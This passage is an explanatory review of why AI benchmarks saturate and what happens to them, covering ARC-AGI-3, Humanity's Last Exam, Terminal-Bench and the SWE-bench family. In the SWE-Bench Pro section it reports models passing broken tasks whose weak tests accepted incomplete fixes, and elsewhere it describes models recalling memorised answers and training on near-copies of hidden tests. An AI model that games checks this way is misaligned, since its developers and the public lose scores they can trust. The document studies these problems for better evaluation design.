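Age alone has a small effect on saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend isn't statistically significant. Saturation is much more strongly related to age under Deveci and Ataman's cutoff. Of the 25 benchmarks on which no model had reached 80%, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. Under that cutoff, a benchmark stays saturated once a model has passed 80%, whereas the index can fall again whenever one model pulls ahead.

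It is also unclear why a benchmark's age would matter. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimizing their models for the same test, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Models also improve in general as a benchmark gets older. Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, so the scores on old benchmarks may be out of date.

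The effect of test size is partly built into the index. More items mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index, even if the models' scores stay the same. For example, scores of 90% and 86% give an index of 0.93 on 100 items, 0.84 on 500 and 0.58 on 5,000. The advice to build larger tests is sound because they separate models better, but this follows from basic statistics and doesn't depend on the survey.

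The finding about private items is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, a sample of four would still contain two or more saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time. The study therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit. It does show that secrecy doesn't always prevent saturation, as expected, because models can master a secret test by getting better at the skill it measures.

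The comparison of answer formats, with 28 multiple-choice or similar benchmarks and 31 open-ended ones of similar age, is more informative than the comparison of templates, which had 14 benchmarks in one group and 46 in the other. Either comparison could still have missed a moderate effect.

Expert-written benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI, were less saturated than others of comparable age. The comparison is difficult because crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and experts may also just write harder questions. A benchmark on which models start at 5% should take longer to saturate than one on which they start at 60%, whoever wrote it. The team recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper, which would give a rough measure of starting difficulty, but didn't include it as a predictor in the regression.

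### Starting difficulty and spread

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to estimate how long a benchmark will last from its difficulty. They fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, α is large and scores rise quickly once models reach that level. If they range from easy to very hard, α is small and scores rise slowly.

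By one estimate, the capability of the best models rises by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, the top score on a benchmark with an α of 8 would go from 10% to 90% in about one year, compared with about four years for a benchmark with an α of 2.

A wide range of difficulty therefore makes a benchmark last longer, but fewer of its items are close to the ability of the best models at any time, so it needs more items to separate those models as well as a narrower benchmark would. Items that are too hard for every current model can't yet distinguish between models, but they become useful as models improve. Some developers similarly keep never-solved tasks for later in training.

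The forecast depends on a steady trend and on a single number for capability, which hides differences between tasks such as coding and image tasks. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them yet. If so, those benchmarks would saturate sooner than the equation predicts.

A benchmark can become easier than intended and still separate strong models from weak ones. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, chose items for one of its parts using models available on 24 August 2026, and aimed for scores between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard had scored above that range. Scores still ran from 0% to 91.6%, so the test clearly distinguished strong models from weak ones. That spread doesn't show whether the test could separate the top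 five models, which is what the saturation index measures.

### Who can write the replacements

If the most useful items are always near the limit of what the best models can do, someone has to keep writing harder ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, built an economic model of this problem. In their model, an item's power to separate leading models is

φ(item difficulty − frontier capability) × (1 − exposure)

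The function φ peaks at zero, where the item's difficulty equals the capability of the best models. Exposure measures, from 0 to 1, how far developers or models already know the item or have optimized for it. As capability rises, easy items lose their value first, and a growing share of the benchmark's remaining value comes from its hardest items.

Esposito and Zhang then assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last because fewer people can write the items. They call these writers the "evaluative 1%", people who combine deep knowledge of a field with practical judgment, an understanding of how AI systems fail, and skill at designing tests. Hiring thousands of less expert writers would mostly produce more easy and medium items.

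The organization that pays for new items also gets only part of the benefit. Suppose updating a benchmark costs $1 million and is worth a total of $3 million to everyone who relies on the scores, but its maker can capture only 20% of that value. The maker would gain only $600,000, so it won't do the update unless someone else helps pay.

The evidence offered for scarcity is pay records for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through a company called micro1. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

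This supports the claim that people who can do difficult evaluation work are scarce. It doesn't show that costs rise faster and faster with difficulty, and the records cover evaluation work in general rather than writing benchmark items. Esposito also has an interest in the conclusion, since *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists him as chief economist of micro1, which supplies this kind of labour.

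The argument is weakest where a program can check the answer. For example, Fan and colleagues' AI agents made terminal environments harder until three strong models no longer solved them, and a Sudoku generator can produce harder puzzles without an expert writing each one. The argument is stronger for work such as diagnosing an unusual illness from conflicting test results, where several specialists may have to agree on the right answer before anyone can grade a model's answer.

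## What happens to benchmarks that become too easy

When a benchmark becomes too easy, its makers can repair it, write a harder version, hide the answers or stop using it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some benchmarks run out of hard items, some turn out to be partly broken, and models have already seen the answers to others.

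### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a typical person needed. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 25 March 2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier models.

At first, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, so the scores were barely useful for ranking models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize instead studied 160 of the two models' games and found three recurring kinds of mistake.

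By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI then tripled its score without changing the model. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI attributes the gain to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC series, considered such settings fair if every customer could use them, but ruled out software custom-made for the test.

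Custom software can make an even bigger difference. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% without this software and 95% with it. The 95% is slightly inflated because the team replayed games that went badly and kept the better score.

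In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games.

The table shows later results from ARC Prize and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
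|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The benchmark is saturated on the adapted setups, but on the standard setup the same games separate the three models by 31 points, and a different model ranks first. The standard setup leaves each model to decide what to write in its notes, so it partly measures note-taking. Someone choosing a model for real work may care more about the adapted score, since customers can use those settings too.

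Many news stories compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the first score came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage made this mistake.

Much cheaper systems also do well now. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that a system using an open model on a single graphics card, with no internet access, scored 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard.

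ARC Prize now reports results for both setups. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, has lasted longer. Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with access to tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

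The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. It is already fairly easy for leading models, and Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Removing faulty questions makes it more likely that an answer marked wrong is the model's mistake, but it doesn't necessarily make a test last longer.

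Terminal-Bench, whose tasks include building the Linux kernel from source code and training a machine-learning model, has gone through several versions. Scores on version 2.0 depended partly on the machine's resources, and version 4.0 has limits chosen to avoid this. Fan and colleagues trained a model with only 27 billion weights to score 71.5% on version 2.1.

Repairs like these can raise scores even when the models haven't improved. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks always run out of time, and a model solves 60 of the other 90. If longer time limits let it solve 7 of those 10, its score rises from 60% to 67%. To measure progress across versions, someone has to run the old models again on the new version.

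### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench Verified was created to repair an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and 500 problems were kept. OpenAI announced the result in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024). According to Anthropic, models' scores later rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year.

The last part of that rise was slow, with the best score going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

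- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

That comes to about 82 flawed problems out of 500. A model that solved all the problems except these would score 83.6%, so the best model was already close to the highest score it could fairly get. The real limit could be lower, because the audit didn't cover 362 of the problems.

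OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS also switched its public dashboard to the new test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

SWE-Bench Pro also stopped being useful quickly. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

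Even by the lower count of broken tasks, the top model's score of 80.3% is unreliable. A model that solved all 531 remaining tasks would score 72.6%, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those had weak tests that accepted incomplete fixes. On others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or already known it.

Dan and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro V2 shows that repairing tasks that have become too easy can be affordable. But the software the tasks are based on is still public, so models can still learn the answers from it.

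### When models have seen the answers

OpenAI looked for such exposure in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

One problem required a setting called `edit_only`, which its description didn't mention. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the developers had added this setting around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible without such knowledge. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 problems, so exposure could account for much of the recent progress, though OpenAI didn't measure how much.

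Keeping the test private doesn't fully solve this, because a developer can train on close substitutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on that benchmark, describes how:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public examples.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process.

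A model trained on millions of puzzles may have practised on something close to almost every hidden item. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two ARC benchmarks. As evidence, it points out that Gemini 3 matched the puzzles' numbers to the right colours when the prompt gave neither the colours nor the benchmark's name. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, but not that anyone trained it on millions of puzzles in this way.

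The loop resembles the methods that keep RL training supplied with new tasks. A benchmark with public examples and a reliable automatic checker is easy to turn into a training environment, so such benchmarks may stop being useful sooner as task generators improve. The foundation addresses this by making the hidden items different in kind from the public ones.

Sometimes a task's answer becomes public for good reasons. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training method. The goal was to match the gain from a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Models that had never seen the method achieved at most 15% of its gain, despite running experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are poor evidence that they can invent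 one. To repeat the test on future models, Epoch AI would need to find another method that they haven't seen.

### What each replacement gives up

**A harder version** makes it difficult to compare models over time. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and neither score alone measures how much it had improved on earlier models. Ho and colleagues' equation can put different benchmarks on one scale, but only if some models have informative scores on both. If every model scores near 100% on the old test and near 0% on the new one, the scores give little information about how much harder the new test is.

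**Hidden or regularly replaced items** cost money and are harder for outsiders to check. ARC Prize tested its games on about 500 people, paying $115 per 90-minute session plus $5 for each completed game. That is at least $57,500 if each person attended one session, excluding design costs. Secrecy can also leave flawed items undetected; OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro by reading its public tasks. Flaws seem to be common. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had approved one benchmark, judged three to be flawed and found too little information to judge four others.

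Real work takes longer to grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models 11 jobs from their own organization, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models scored 65% on average. These jobs are closer to what an employer wants than a typical coding puzzle is, but each makes up about 9% of the average, so a single odd job could noticeably change the result.

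**Unsolved research questions** avoid the problem of known answers, but only until someone publishes the solutions and later models can learn them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors judge the agents' work. With six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Judges who know the subject this well are ideal, but they can supply only a few questions.

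**Retiring a benchmark** ends a record that people may have followed for years. It is also hard to do, because the most widely used benchmarks are the ones people are most likely to keep using, as CAIS's *Devising ML Metrics* points out. A researcher with a new model wants to compare it with published scores, which are mostly on the old test.

A benchmark that is too easy for frontier models can still be useful for smaller ones. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model scored only 29.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which left plenty of room to measure improvement. Flawed tests and prior exposure to the problems could still distort the measurement, but the same flaws would affect both versions of the model.

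### Turning a solved test into a regression test

A developer can also keep a solved benchmark to check that a model hasn't lost an ability. Anthropic calls this a *regression* test and recommends a pass rate of nearly 100%. The developer can move tasks that the model has learned to solve reliably into the regression set, which the developer runs after every change.

A saturated test is good at detecting regressions because a model that nearly always succeeds has very steady scores. Suppose a test has 40 tasks with five attempts at each, and an update to the model breaks its handling of leap years, so that it always fails two of the tasks. Those ten failures would lower its score by about five percentage points, a drop that is easy to notice when the score normally barely changes.

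| Usual pass rate on every task | Typical random variation in the score | Drop caused by the two broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 99% | 0.7 points | about 5 points |

The developer would easily miss the drop in the first case and almost certainly notice it in the second. Nguyen and colleagues' models forgot how to solve easier problems during long training on hard ones. A regression test could reveal such a loss early.

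Regression tests that a model almost always passes are worse than harder tasks at detecting a slight decline in general ability. If the log-odds of success fall by 1 on every task, a pass rate of 50% drops to 27%, but one of 99% drops only to 97%. A developer therefore still needs some harder tasks. A model that has memorized the fix for a particular task may also keep passing it after losing the general skill.

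### How hard a new benchmark should be

Designers often hear that models should score as low as possible when a benchmark launches. One common target is a top score between 0.1% and 10%, because a low score leaves room for improvement and a score above zero shows that at least some tasks are solvable.

The low end of that range is too low for comparing models. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, a model with an average pass rate of 0.1% would score zero about 60% of the time. Distinguishing it from a model with twice the pass rate would take about 12,000 attempts by each model, compared with about 220 to distinguish 5% from 10%.

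A low starting score doesn't guarantee a long life either.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (standard setup) | 0.26% | 62.7% | 5 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40% | over 80% | 1 year |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 74.2% (with tools) | 22 months |

The benchmark with the lowest starting score rose fastest, though four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern. A likely reason is that its games share the same main obstacle, which is working out the rules. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. An advance that helps a model work out unfamiliar rules can therefore raise its score on many games at once, which corresponds to a steep slope in Ho and colleagues' equation.

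No one could have known this from the launch score, because a model scores zero whether a task is slightly too hard or far too hard.

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, advises designers to aim for low scores at launch and has also suggested a target of "-200%". A benchmark that counts solved tasks can't score below zero, so he presumably means tasks so hard that models will still score zero after a lot of progress. Such a benchmark might last longer, but it couldn't rank models until they started solving tasks, and the designer would need some other proof that the tasks were solvable.

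shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that minimizing launch scores is the wrong goal. A designer should instead think of every way to raise the score, because developers and models will eventually find the easiest. For ARC-AGI-3, one easy way was to change the software around the model, and for SWE-bench Verified it was to know the original fixes. A designer could look for such routes before launch by giving current models better software, or by checking whether they can recall the answers.
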